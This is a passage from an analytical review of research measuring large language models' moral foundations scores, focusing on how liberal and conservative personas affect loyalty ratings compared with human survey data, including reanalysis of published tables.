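Several later studies, including *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues), use moral foundations theory to compare models with people. The largest test of plain labels is in *Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025), which used 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 176 billion parameters. Each model completed the MFQ 50 times with no persona and 50 times each as a liberal, a moderate and a conservative, for a total of 2,400 questionnaires. The conservative prompt was "You are a politically and ethically Conservative", which goes a little further than a political label because it also assigns the model conservative ethics.

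Münker first measured how much a model's answers to the same item varied between runs. The average variance was 0.150 without a persona, 0.184 with a liberal persona, 0.237 with a conservative one and 0.372 with a moderate one. He takes this as evidence that personas make models less consistent. But these averages cover only seven of the 12 models, and a few of those account for most of the increase. Qwen 72B's variance was 1.122 with the moderate persona, and without that model the moderate average falls to about 0.25. Four of the seven models were more consistent with a liberal persona than with none.

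The variation is also small compared with the loyalty gap. A variance of 0.237 means that a conservative persona's answer to one item typically differs from its own average by about half a point. If the six loyalty items vary independently, the loyalty score will vary by about 0.2, and the average of 50 runs by about 0.03. An average of 50 runs is therefore precise enough to detect a gap of 0.3, the size of the gap among humans. People who share a political label differ from one another by close to a full point. Münker notes that some variation may be realistic, and that nobody has yet established how much would be human-like.

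The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem for loyalty scores. Münker's published example defines the usual ratings from 0 to 5 but requires the model to answer from 1 to 5, so a model given a persona that strongly rejects a loyalty statement can't choose the lowest rating.

This would raise low scores most, and liberals' loyalty scores are usually lower. Suppose a liberal persona would rate the six loyalty items 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2, for a score of 1.0. If it has to turn each 0 into a 1, the score becomes 1.33. A conservative persona with ratings of 3, 2, 2, 3, 1 and 3 keeps its score of 2.33, so the loyalty gap shrinks from 1.33 to 1.0. Alternatively, the model may ignore the definitions and treat 1 to 5 as the whole scale, so that a score of 2 becomes 2.6, a score of 4 becomes 4.2, and every gap shrinks by a fifth. Either way, the measured loyalty gap is too small. It is unclear how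 often this happened because the paper doesn't give the answers item by item or explain how it handled any 0s.

### How well the personas matched people

Münker compared his personas with the same three human samples that Abdulhai and colleagues had used. The average gap was 0.665 between liberal personas and human liberals, and 0.972 between conservative personas and human conservatives. Münker describes these figures as mean squared errors in the text but as absolute differences in the caption of the full table. The caption is almost certainly right, for a reason given below, so a typical conservative persona differed from real conservatives by about one point per foundation on a six-point scale. Conservative personas matched less well than liberal ones in all three samples, most clearly among the anonymous users (0.85 against 0.46 for liberals).

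These are the distances from the anonymous users, averaged over all 12 models:

| Persona | Distance from human liberals | Distance from human conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Conservative | 1.23 | 0.85 |

Political labels nearly always moved the models toward the matching human group. All 12 conservative personas were closer to conservatives than to liberals, and 11 of the 12 liberal personas were closer to liberals, with Gemma 7B the exception. But the conservative label was hardly better than the liberal one at making models answer like real conservatives (distances of 0.85 and 0.94). In at least eight of the 12 models, the moderate persona was closer to human conservatives than the conservative persona was. The same was true of DaVinci2, whose distance from human conservatives was 1.770 with the moderate label and 2.437 with the conservative one.

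Münker concludes that the models have no built-in concept of these ideologies, at least none that his method can capture. That seems too strong, because a model with no concept of conservatism would not shift its answers in the correct direction this reliably. He also attributes the worse match for conservatives to a left-leaning bias in the models, but a persona that is more conservative than actual conservatives could produce the same result.

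His table contains some evidence for the second explanation, this time on loyalty. For the conservative personas of five models (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 72B and Mixtral 8x7B), the difference between the distances to any two of the nine human groups is the same across models, to three decimal places. For example, Llama 3 70B is 2.215 from American liberals and 1.615 from anonymous liberals, a difference of 0.600. Gemma 2 is closer to both, at 1.820 and 1.220, but the difference is again 0.600.

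This pattern arises when a persona's scores lie outside the range of the human groups' averages. If its loyalty score is higher than every group's average, raising it a little further adds the same amount to all nine distances, so the differences between them stay the same. If the score lay between two groups' averages, raising it would bring it closer to one and further from the other, and the differences would change. They would also change if the figures were squared errors, which is why the caption is more believable than the text. Five models would be very unlikely to agree this closely unless each persona's scores on all five foundations, including loyalty, were outside the range of the nine human groups.

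The distances can't show whether loyalty was above or below that range. It was probably above, because other studies find higher loyalty scores for conservative personas. The restricted rating scale would not explain a score above the range, because it mainly raises low scores.

### Why direction and match are separate findings

Shifting in the right direction under a political label and matching human loyalty scores are separate results, and a model can achieve either without the other. Suppose human liberals score 2.2 on loyalty and human conservatives score 2.5, which is close to the 2012 averages. A model that scores 1.5 as a liberal and 4.5 as a conservative has a gap in the right direction, but the gap is ten times too large and its conservative score is 2 points too high. A model that scores 2.4 with both labels is within 0.2 points of each human group, even though the label has no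 effect on its score.

The loyalty gap between two personas is the right measure of whether the model associates politics with loyalty. For a researcher who wants to use the model in place of survey respondents, the distance between the model's scores and people's scores matters more. Neither measure can replace the other. Distance adds up the differences across all five moral foundations, so a persona can get closer overall to the group it is meant to represent while its loyalty score moves further from that group's.

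In the debate study by Liu and colleagues, conservative personas valued loyalty more than liberal ones did, but the study provides evidence only on the direction of this difference. Of the six traits in each persona, ideology produced the most distinct moral profiles. Age, social class and country had weaker effects, and some were not statistically significant. The findings were broadly similar across the four models, although Qwen3 differed in whom it tended to blame.

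The loyalty scores in this study are not on the MFQ's scale. The paper shows them only in charts and compares them with earlier psychological research in general terms, not with the scores of actual liberals and conservatives. So we can't tell whether conservative personas put as much weight on loyalty as actual conservatives do, or far more.

When Liu and colleagues also ran the models without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 on a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are). This was higher than its average with any of the persona traits, including all four ideologies. Llama 4's scores shifted in the opposite direction. Giving a model any identity seems to change its answers, whatever the identity's politics. If the same is true of loyalty ratings, part of the difference between a conservative persona's score and the default comes from having a persona at all, which is a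 reason to compare personas with each other as well as with the default.

### Newer models

There doesn't yet seem to be a published study that gives the MFQ with a plain liberal or conservative label to a model released in 2026. Research from this year has mostly varied something else. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reverses the usual experiment, by giving models moral values and measuring how their answers to a political test change. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) varies personas' cultural attitudes and reports their loyalty scores on the MFQ-2:

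| Persona's national pride | Average loyalty score |
|---|---|
| Not proud at all | 2.767 |
| Not very proud | 3.033 |
| Somewhat proud | 3.825 |
| Very proud | 4.605 |

A difference of 1.8 points is very large on the MFQ-2's scale of 1 to 5. However, national pride is close to what a loyalty questionnaire measures, so these prompts already contain much of the answer. Like the line about sacrificing oneself for one's country, they show that a prompt can change the loyalty score a lot, but not that the word "conservative" would change it as much.

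*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) is the closest recent test with the original five foundations. Andersen and Dichas gave a Norwegian version of the questionnaire to six open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 and three Qwen models, and compared the models with 1,282 Norwegians. They used personas rather than political labels: a "binding" persona that valued loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions, and tradition, and an "individualizing" persona that cared about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly.

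In this version, the six ratings for each foundation run from 1 to 6 and add up to a score between 6 and 36. Andersen and Dichas measured how much higher the binding foundations scored with the binding persona than with the individualizing one, then added how much higher care and fairness scored with the individualizing persona than with the binding one. The total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B, out of a possible 60. Gemma 4's scores therefore shifted by an average of about 16 points per foundation, more than three times the standard deviation of any foundation among the Norwegians. The paper doesn't break the shift down by foundation, so loyalty's share is unknown. The binding persona also mentions loyalty by name, which makes this a much easier test than a political label.

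The remaining three models had scores near the Norwegian average on every foundation, but this match is misleading because their answers stayed near the middle of the scale whatever the item was about. Two of them, NorMistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, shifted by less than 2 points between the two personas. Andersen and Dichas caught the problem with the questionnaire's two attention checks, one that any attentive person should rate low and one that they should rate high. Neither Abdulhai and colleagues nor Münker reports screening models this way, although the MFQ they used contains two such items.

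Even for models that pass the attention checks, how closely their answers match the Norwegian average depends on how the rating scale is numbered. Andersen and Dichas ran the questionnaire once with 1 as the lowest rating and once with 1 as the highest, then converted the answers to the same scale. Their measure of distance from the Norwegian average accounts for how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations correlate. Reversing the numbers cut that distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4, and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing the attention checks with the normal scale but only about 30% with the reversed one, which suggests that it was responding to the numbers more than to their meaning. When the prompt described the model as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, its chance of passing with the reversed scale rose to about 98%.

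## Do models exaggerate the loyalty gap between liberals and conservatives?

Models exaggerate the loyalty gap between liberals and conservatives in raw points, at least in the one study that reports enough to calculate it. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared models with the American volunteers from the 2009 research on moral foundations. From their figures, the loyalty gap was about 0.3 points among real people, 0.9 when a prompt gave the model a political label and 1.6 when it gave the model a biography. The biography result looks like real exaggeration, though the researchers wrote the biographies to be very typical of each side. The label result is harder to interpret because the conservative persona scored too high on all five foundations, not only on loyalty.

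### Four models and three kinds of prompt

The Tulane University researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few of the usual restrictions. All four are well behind current models. The researchers acknowledge that their main comparisons pool the models' answers, so the results are averages across models that may have behaved quite differently.

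The models rated statements such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns". For the default scores, the prompt contained only instructions on how to answer. The label prompt had the model answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". That last phrase, if it had any effect, should have made the answers less exaggerated.

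There were also 28 biographical personas, 14 for each side, built from traits that Pew Research Center surveys associate with liberals or conservatives. One of the conservatives is John Davidson, 61, a Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa and went to work straight after high school. One of the liberals is Mai Chen, 27, an agnostic who runs a tech startup and organizes community hackathons. (She lives in Singapore, although the human comparison group contains only US residents and citizens.)

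None of the biographies calls the person liberal or conservative. But one of the paper's research questions describes the personas as an addition to a political identity, so the prompts may also have included a label. If so, the biographical gap includes the label's effect. The paper is also inconsistent about one persona, a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico, who is listed as liberal in the main text and conservative in the appendix.

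### Working out the gaps

The results table in the published version, from the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, gives differences between pairs of averages rather than the averages themselves. The paper doesn't report the loyalty gaps below, which are calculated from that table.

The default loyalty score was 0.950 points above the average for real liberals and 0.664 above the average for real conservatives. Real conservatives must therefore have scored 0.950 − 0.664 = 0.286 points higher than real liberals. The other two gaps follow in the same way, with the default score as the common reference point:

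| Who answered | Liberals, relative to the default | Conservatives, relative to the default | Loyalty gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | −0.950 | −0.664 | 0.286 |
| Models with label prompts | −0.755 | +0.132 | 0.887 |
| Models with biographical personas | −1.114 | +0.470 | 1.584 |

The gap with labels is about 3.1 times the human one, and the gap with biographies is about 5.5 times.

The signs in the published table are unreliable, but most of the differences can be checked another way. With the liberal label, the loyalty score should be 0.950 − 0.755 = 0.195 above real liberals, which matches the table. With the liberal biographies, the difference from real liberals should be 0.950 − 1.114 = −0.164, but the table gives 0.164. The direct comparison between liberal labels and liberal biographies, −0.359, confirms the minus sign, since 0.195 − 0.359 is also −0.164. The liberal biographies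 therefore scored slightly below real liberals on loyalty. Some of the other foundations have similar sign errors, and correcting them makes the whole table consistent to within rounding.

Some of the effect sizes, which are differences between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, are also wrong. The table gives loyalty effect sizes of 0.616 and 0.118 for the default against the two labels, then repeats both numbers for the default against the two sets of biographies, although the mean differences are much larger for the biographies. For the conservative biographies, a mean difference of 0.470 and an effect size of 0.118 would require a standard deviation of about 4, but the largest possible on a six-point scale is about 2.5. The mean differences agree with one another and are much safer to use.

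### Offsets that cancel and offsets that don't

The paper describes ratings from 1 to 6, but its prompt uses a scale of 0 to 5. If the researchers scored the models' answers on one scale and the human answers on the other, every model score would be one point too high or too low compared with the human scores. Models might also agree with statements more than people do. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues noticed that the models' default scores were above the human averages on every foundation, but couldn't tell whether the models or the prompt caused this.

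An offset like this changes the distance between a persona and real people, but it doesn't change the gap between two personas if both have the same offset. Call the offset *k*, and let *C* and *L* be the scores that the conservative and liberal personas would have had without it:

(*C* + *k*) − (*L* + *k*) = *C* − *L*

This is why the loyalty gap is more trustworthy than the paper's comparisons with real people. With labels, the liberal persona scored 0.195 above real liberals and the conservative persona scored 0.796 above real conservatives, so the conservative persona looks less accurate. But if *k* is 0.5, the liberal persona is about 0.3 too low and the conservative persona about 0.3 too high. The gap is 0.887 in either case.

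Most of that gap comes from the liberal label, which lowered the loyalty score by 0.755 points. The conservative label raised it by 0.132 points, which was not statistically significant. Fairness was the only foundation on which the conservative label made a significant difference. The models' default answers already resembled the answers they gave as conservatives, as Abdulhai and colleagues also found with DaVinci2. However, a general tendency to agree with statements could produce this resemblance without any conservative leaning.

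The offset doesn't cancel if it differs between the two personas, and the other foundations suggest that it might. These gaps come from the same table by the same arithmetic:

| Foundation | Real people | Label prompts | Labels minus people | Biographical personas | Biographies minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | +0.03 | +0.58 | −0.28 | +0.27 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | +0.53 | −0.32 | +0.35 |
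| Loyalty | +0.29 | +0.89 | +0.60 | +1.58 | +1.30 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | +0.73 | +2.74 | +1.92 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.50 | +0.46 | +2.57 | +1.53 |

With labels, the conservative score minus the liberal score is higher in models than in humans on every foundation, by about half to three quarters of a point. This widens the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity, where conservatives score higher, and nearly closes the gaps on care and fairness, where liberals score higher. If models had simply exaggerated the political difference, the gaps on care and fairness would have widened too. A simpler description is that the liberal persona answered roughly like a real liberal, while the conservative persona answered like a real conservative who agrees more with everything.

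Ipsatizing (subtracting each respondent's overall average) removes a difference of this kind. The loyalty gap is then 0.10 for real people, 0.12 for label prompts and 0.32 for biographical personas. On this measure, label prompts barely exaggerate the gap, but biographical personas still produce one about three times as large as the human gap.

Ipsatizing may overcorrect because three of the five foundations are binding. A persona with a real concern for all three will have a higher overall average, so the correction removes some of that concern along with any habit of agreeing. Still, the excess with labels is fairly similar across the foundations, so the 0.89 is weak evidence that models exaggerate loyalty in particular. The biographies are better evidence because the excess with them is much larger on the binding foundations.

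The human figure of 0.286 may be too low for a fair comparison with the models. It is close to the average of the human gaps on the two parts of the questionnaire (0.12 for the relevance ratings and 0.47 for the statements), and the human figures for the other four foundations also match their two-part averages. But the paper describes giving the models only statements to rate. If so, the fair human comparison is 0.47, and the models' raw gap is 1.9 times as large as the human one with labels and 3.4 times as large with biographies. The ipsatized comparison would hardly change, because the human gap would be 0.11 instead of 0.10.

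### People exaggerate too

In their 2012 study, Graham and colleagues asked volunteers to answer a questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would, which is the nearest human equivalent of a label prompt. These were the same volunteers whose own answers serve as the human data above. The questionnaire had two parts, the relevance ratings and the statements, and each part could be answered as oneself, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Each volunteer completed four of these six versions, chosen at random.

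These are the average loyalty scores:

| Part of the questionnaire | Actual liberals | "Typical liberal" | Actual conservatives | "Typical conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ratings | 2.60 | 2.53 | 2.72 | 3.12 |
| Statements | 1.85 | 1.81 | 2.32 | 2.96 |

The volunteers correctly guessed that conservatives score higher on loyalty than liberals, but they overestimated the gap. They put it at 0.58 on the relevance ratings and 1.15 on the statements, an average of about 0.87, while the real gap was about 0.30. Nearly all of the error came from overestimating conservatives' scores. Their estimates for liberals were within a tenth of a point of real liberals' scores on both parts.

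Liberals, moderates and conservatives all exaggerated the loyalty gap, and conservatives did so even when describing their own side. Averaged over the two parts, liberals imagined a gap of about 1.1 points, moderates 0.7 and conservatives 0.5. Graham and colleagues suggest that people of all political views share the same stereotypes of each side. The results fit this better than the idea that people just think badly of their opponents.

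With labels, the models' loyalty gap was 0.89, almost identical to the 0.87 that people imagined. Rather than showing that the models learned the stereotype, this match may be partly a coincidence that arose because people exaggerated the political differences and the models' conservative agreed more with everything. The gaps also match for authority (1.55 for both) and are fairly close for purity (1.50 for models, 1.72 for people), but they differ for care and fairness. People imagined gaps of −1.16 and −1.41 there, about twice the real ones, because they pictured a conservative with little concern for either. The models' conservative scored 0.80 points higher than real conservatives on care. After ipsatizing, the imagined loyalty gap is still 0.55, against 0.12 for the models.

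It's also possible that the models absorbed the stereotype, but that training as an assistant makes them express concern for others whichever persona they are given. Testing the same models without assistant training would help separate these explanations. If the conservative persona's care score dropped sharply in those models, the stereotype explanation would be much more plausible.

### Where the exaggeration could come from

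There is some direct evidence that political personas draw on partisan writing. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They measured how closely pairs of concepts, such as good–bad and collective–individual, line up in the models' internal representations, and how this changes between the two personas. They then made the same comparison between two sets of word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it. One set came from liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and the other from conservative ones. The liberal–conservative differences in the models and those in the embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64.

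Campaign emails and partisan podcasts are presumably more polarized than the average voter, so a model that learned from them could well exaggerate the gap. A correlation can't show whether it does, because the correlation would stay the same if the model doubled every difference between liberal and conservative text. Imitating conservative writing also might not produce a high loyalty score, since Frimer found that conservatives used slightly fewer loyalty words than liberals. A loyalty stereotype seems more likely to come from what people write *about* conservatives.

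The model may also take the label too literally. "Conservative" is the only information it has about the person, so it may answer as a committed partisan, while many real conservatives are only slightly conservative. Graham and colleagues raised the same possibility for their volunteers, who might have taken "typical" to mean someone who follows the party line. To check, they compared the imagined answers with those of people at the two ends of the political scale. These extreme partisans differed in loyalty by 0.06 on the relevance ratings and 0.79 on the statements, or about 0.43 on average. The models' gap was twice as large with labels and about four times as large with biographies. The extreme groups were small, so 0.43 is imprecise, but playing a strong partisan doesn't seem enough to explain the models' raw scores.

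A literal reading explains more for the biographies, because they contain a good deal about loyalty. Twelve of the 14 conservatives are Christian or belong to a church, several followed a parent into a trade, and one has worked at the same plant for 30 years. None of the 14 liberals is conventionally religious, and five have to some extent left behind a traditional, religious or conservative background. A model could give the factory worker a high loyalty score and the young atheist from a conservative family a low one without inferring how either of them votes.

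The researchers also chose the traits to be extreme. The most typical personas combine seven to nine traits associated with one side, and the paper describes them as a baseline for the most extreme responses to expect. Almost any set of answers from these personas will look exaggerated next to those of average liberals and conservatives. It would be fairer to compare them with real 60-year-old Protestant shopkeepers in rural Iowa and real agnostic founders in their twenties. The loyalty gap between those two groups is probably larger than 0.3, but the researchers didn't measure it.

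A third explanation is that models leave out the variety within each group. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that models used in place of human participants can "misportray and flatten identity groups". Flattening can widen the gap if the model gives each group's majority answer every time. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals slightly agree with a loyalty statement (a rating of 3), and the rest of each group slightly disagree (a rating of 2). The averages are 2.55 and 2.45, a gap of 0.1. If conservative personas always answer 3 and liberal personas always answer 2, the gap becomes 1.0. Flattening doesn't widen the gap if answers move closer to their group's average but leave that average unchanged.

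Something similar could happen across the four loyalty statements from 2009. People often agree with one and reject another, but a model that applies the stereotype that conservatives are loyal might give the loyal answer to all four.

It is unclear whether the models flattened the variation among conservatives. Dividing the difference in scores between conservative biographies and real conservatives by its effect size gives a rough estimate of how much the answers varied. For authority the result is 0.5 points, which suggests that the personas gave very uniform answers. For loyalty it is 1.3 points, more than the spread among real conservatives, so there is no sign of flattening there. However, the effect sizes contain known errors, so this evidence is at best a hint.

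The human data may also be out of date, as Smith-Vaniz and colleagues point out. If liberals and conservatives have moved apart on loyalty since 2009, the models could be closer to today's partisans than the comparison suggests. But the real gap would have to have tripled to match the one the label prompts produce, and the 2021 meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues doesn't suggest that it has. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale had people compare moral violations with one another instead of rating abstract principles, and found the two sides much alike. The age of the data also can't explain the exaggeration in the 2012 study, because the same volunteers gave both the real answers and the imagined ones at the same time.

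Sampling error is far too small to explain the poor match for conservatives, though Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also suggest that the sample may have included too few of them. It included 500, and an average over even 300 people has a margin of error of about 0.1 on this scale, compared with a difference of 0.8.

### The case for faithful simulation

Some researchers are much more optimistic about using models to stand in for groups of people. The best-known statement of this view is *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, which introduced the idea of algorithmic fidelity. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) defines this as the extent to which a model's outputs reflect the beliefs and attitudes of the group it is simulating. Findings from the model should carry over to real people when fidelity is high, but not when it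 is low.

Argyle and colleagues argue that a language model contains many distributions of text, and that the right context can make it draw on the distribution for a particular group. They also argue that humanlike output comes from humanlike associations between concepts, which is a stronger claim than that models pick up human biases from text. They don't claim that a model can simulate a specific individual or that every response will make sense.

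The loyalty results contradict this less directly than they seem to, because the claim is that outputs will *correlate* with the attitudes of real groups, and a correlation can be high even when a gap is three times too large. Across the five foundations, the gaps that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' models showed with labels have a correlation of 0.99 with the human gaps. Five points are very few, but the models clearly had the order of the foundations roughly right. A researcher could get a reasonable answer from them about which moral concerns divide liberals and conservatives most, but would get a badly wrong one about how far apart the two sides are on loyalty.

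*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* reports similar evidence about direction, based on a check with 100 people. Those who mostly endorsed utilitarian judgments, which weigh actions by their consequences, averaged −3.63 on the economic scale of a political test and −2.37 on the social scale. Those who mostly rejected them averaged −4.40 and −4.23, which is further towards the libertarian left. Models given the corresponding moral views shifted in the same direction. However, the final human groups had only 30 people each, and the check didn't cover loyalty.

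The studies also condition the model differently. Argyle and colleagues created what they call silicon samples by giving a model backstories that match the demographic details of real survey participants. A silicon sample of conservatives therefore includes young, secular and urban ones in their actual proportions, while Smith-Vaniz and colleagues wrote 14 fictional conservatives and made most of them rural, religious and over 45. In *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024), Park and colleagues went beyond demographic details and built simulated people from interviews with real ones. According to Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, these agents closely matched their human counterparts on social surveys and in experiments, and their political differences were in line with the real distribution.

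More information about a person can therefore make a simulation better or worse, depending on where the information comes from. A biography assembled from typical traits leaves out what makes someone an unusual conservative, which an interview would include. The same four models could answer the loyalty items using real respondents' backstories, and their answers could be compared with the respondents' own. If the gap between simulated liberals and conservatives was close to the human gap, that would mean the stereotyped biographies caused most of the exaggeration. If it was still much larger, that would mean the models themselves overstate how strongly politics predicts loyalty.

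## What loyalty score does a model give when no identity is assigned?

Models with no assigned identity often score at least as high on loyalty as people do. The same models also tend to give high ratings to much of the rest of the questionnaire, so their loyalty scores may not reflect a strong concern for loyalty. When they judge specific acts of disloyalty, they are more lenient than people. The default score also changes with the language of the questionnaire, the layout of the rating scale and how researchers handle refusals.

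### Questionnaire scores from recent models

The most recent default score with a human comparison seems to be Gemma 4's, from Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian study of September 2026. They tested a small version with about 4 billion parameters. On the questionnaire's scale of 6 to 36, it scored 24.2 for loyalty, 2.6 points above the Norwegian average. The last column below, which isn't in their paper, shows each difference minus the average of all five, 4.6.

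| Foundation | Gemma 4 | Norwegians | Difference | Difference minus the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 26.7 | +8.0 | +3.4 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 27.0 | +7.7 | +3.1 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 21.6 | +2.6 | −2.0 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 22.0 | +0.1 | −4.5 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 20.0 | +4.7 | +0.1 |

A difference of 2.6 is a little over half the standard deviation among Norwegians, so many of them score higher than Gemma 4 on loyalty. These figures come from the run in which 1 was the lowest rating. When Andersen and Dichas averaged both directions of the scale, Gemma 4's loyalty score was close to the Norwegian average, while its care and fairness scores were still about 6 points above the Norwegian averages. So it is unclear whether Gemma 4 rates loyalty higher than Norwegians do, but the gap between its loyalty and care scores is clearly wider than theirs.

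Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found a similar order in nine larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. They gave each model the MFQ five times in English and five times in Chinese, telling it to answer as an AI. The models generally emphasized fairness and care more than loyalty, authority and purity. Averaged over the nine models, fairness and care were among the scores furthest above the midpoint of their scales, and purity was among those furthest below. Loyalty was in neither group, so it was probably nearer the midpoint.

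### Correcting for general agreement

The default scores from Smith-Vaniz and colleagues show how misleading a raw loyalty score can be. Their four models averaged 0.950 points above real liberals on loyalty and 0.664 above real conservatives. Taken at face value, a model with no identity cares more about loyalty than either side does. But the models scored above both groups on every foundation, by an average of about 0.88 points for liberals and 0.70 for conservatives. Subtracting these averages leaves the part of the difference that is specific to loyalty:

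Compared with liberals: 0.950 − 0.88 = 0.07

Compared with conservatives: 0.664 − 0.70 ≈ −0.04

Relative to their other concerns, the models therefore gave loyalty slightly more weight than liberals do and slightly less than conservatives do. Their high loyalty scores may mostly reflect a tendency to agree with any statement.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues do not report this result, which comes from arithmetic on published averages. The calculation assumes that whatever raised the models' scores raised all five equally. If care and fairness were already near the top of the scale, they had less room to rise, and the correction subtracts too little from loyalty. The calculation also assumes that models and people have the same overall level of moral concern. But the subtraction removes the one-point error that would result if the researchers had scored models and people on different scales.

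For Gemma 4, the same subtraction turns a loyalty score 2.6 points above the Norwegians' into one 2.0 points below. A habit of agreeing is a poor explanation for the higher score, because it should also have raised Gemma 4's authority score, which was level with the Norwegians'. Gemma 4 also passed the attention checks, one of which calls for a low rating, almost every time. The −2.0 is better read as showing that loyalty ranks lower among Gemma 4's concerns than among a typical Norwegian's.

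Research on the general habit of agreeing gives little reason to assume that every model has it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in human surveys, and tests models on more than 37,975 variations of questions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun's questions asked models to classify legal texts in English, German and Polish, and the models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human habit. In the 2026 paper's own tests, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

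Answering yes-or-no questions about a text is fairly different from rating one's own values, so a model could lean towards "no" on the first task and still agree with most of the MFQ. Pairing each loyalty statement with its opposite would directly test for a tendency to agree. A model that agrees both that group loyalty matters more than individual concerns and that it matters less is agreeing regardless of content, and the extent to which it agrees with both would show how much to subtract from its loyalty score.

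### Judging acts of disloyalty

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used the Moral Foundations Vignettes instead of a questionnaire. Each vignette is a single sentence describing someone violating one moral foundation. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The model rates how wrong the behaviour is, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

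Kirgis lists 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the latest from 2025. He sent each vignette as a separate query with no persona. The human ratings came from a 2015 study by Scott Clifford and colleagues, whose sample Kirgis describes as representative of Americans. For each foundation, he subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from the model's rating, then averaged the differences. Kirgis mentions 116 vignettes but elsewhere refers to 100 questions and 16 sets of responses, so it is unclear whether every analysis includes all the vignettes and models.

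Models differed from people most on loyalty violations, which they rated as less wrong than people did. OpenAI's models gave these especially low ratings. On average, models also rated violations of authority and sanctity (purity) as less wrong than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong. A general tendency to agree that any act is wrong can't easily explain this pattern, because it would have raised all the ratings.

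One detail of the scoring might have lowered OpenAI's figures a little. For OpenAI's non-reasoning models and for xAI's models, Kirgis calculated each rating from the probabilities of the three likeliest answers:

score = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + *s*₃*p*₃

Here *s* is a rating and *p* is its probability. If the three probabilities add up to only 0.95, the score is about 5% lower than if they were rescaled to add up to 1. But the scores for xAI's models were calculated the same way and were among the closest to the human ratings, so this is unlikely to explain much.

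Kirgis also used principal component analysis, which condenses many ratings into a few main lines of variation, to find the kinds of vignette on which the models differed most. The largest of these lines was mostly about loyalty. Models that were lenient on loyalty tended to be lenient on authority and sanctity too, as the theory would predict, but care and fairness didn't go together in the same way. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings and gave less weight to loyalty and authority. He had predicted this kind of shift because he expected models that reason more to weigh consequences instead of applying strict rules.

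We don't know whether the trend has continued, because no one seems to have repeated the human comparison with models from 2026. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, citing the small number of questions and the single human sample. He also can't tell which stage of training caused the differences, though models from the same company cluster together, which is consistent with the cause being the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

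He suggests that the loyalty scores arise because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The employee in the vignette, for example, may be disloyal but is presumably telling the truth. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could check it by comparing vignettes in which the disloyal person reveals a truth with vignettes in which they merely leave a group. If honesty is the cause, models should be lenient mainly in the first kind.

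In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 of the vignettes to six chatbots through their public websites, five times each. Loyalty violations averaged 1.50 out of 4, the lowest of the six foundations, against 2.86 for fairness. Claude averaged 1.19 on loyalty, GPT-4 1.30 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.42. The study had no human comparison group. Kirgis found that models and people rank the foundations in roughly the same order, so the low loyalty average may simply mean that the loyalty vignettes describe milder offences.

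The loyalty ratings were also less repeatable than most. On a reliability measure with a maximum of 1, Claude scored .57 for loyalty and Gemini only .05, so Gemini's rating of a loyalty vignette in one round hardly predicted its rating of the same vignette in the next. Part of the reason may be that when a model rates all the loyalty vignettes as about equally wrong, the differences between its ratings are mostly noise.

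### Closer to liberals or to conservatives?

Kirgis reads his results as a liberal slant, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that DaVinci2's default was nearest to conservatives. These findings don't really contradict each other. DaVinci2 is much older than most of the models Kirgis tested. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared it with people grouped by their politics, while Kirgis compared his models with one sample of the general public. He inferred the slant from which foundations the models rated higher, without measuring how close they were to liberals.

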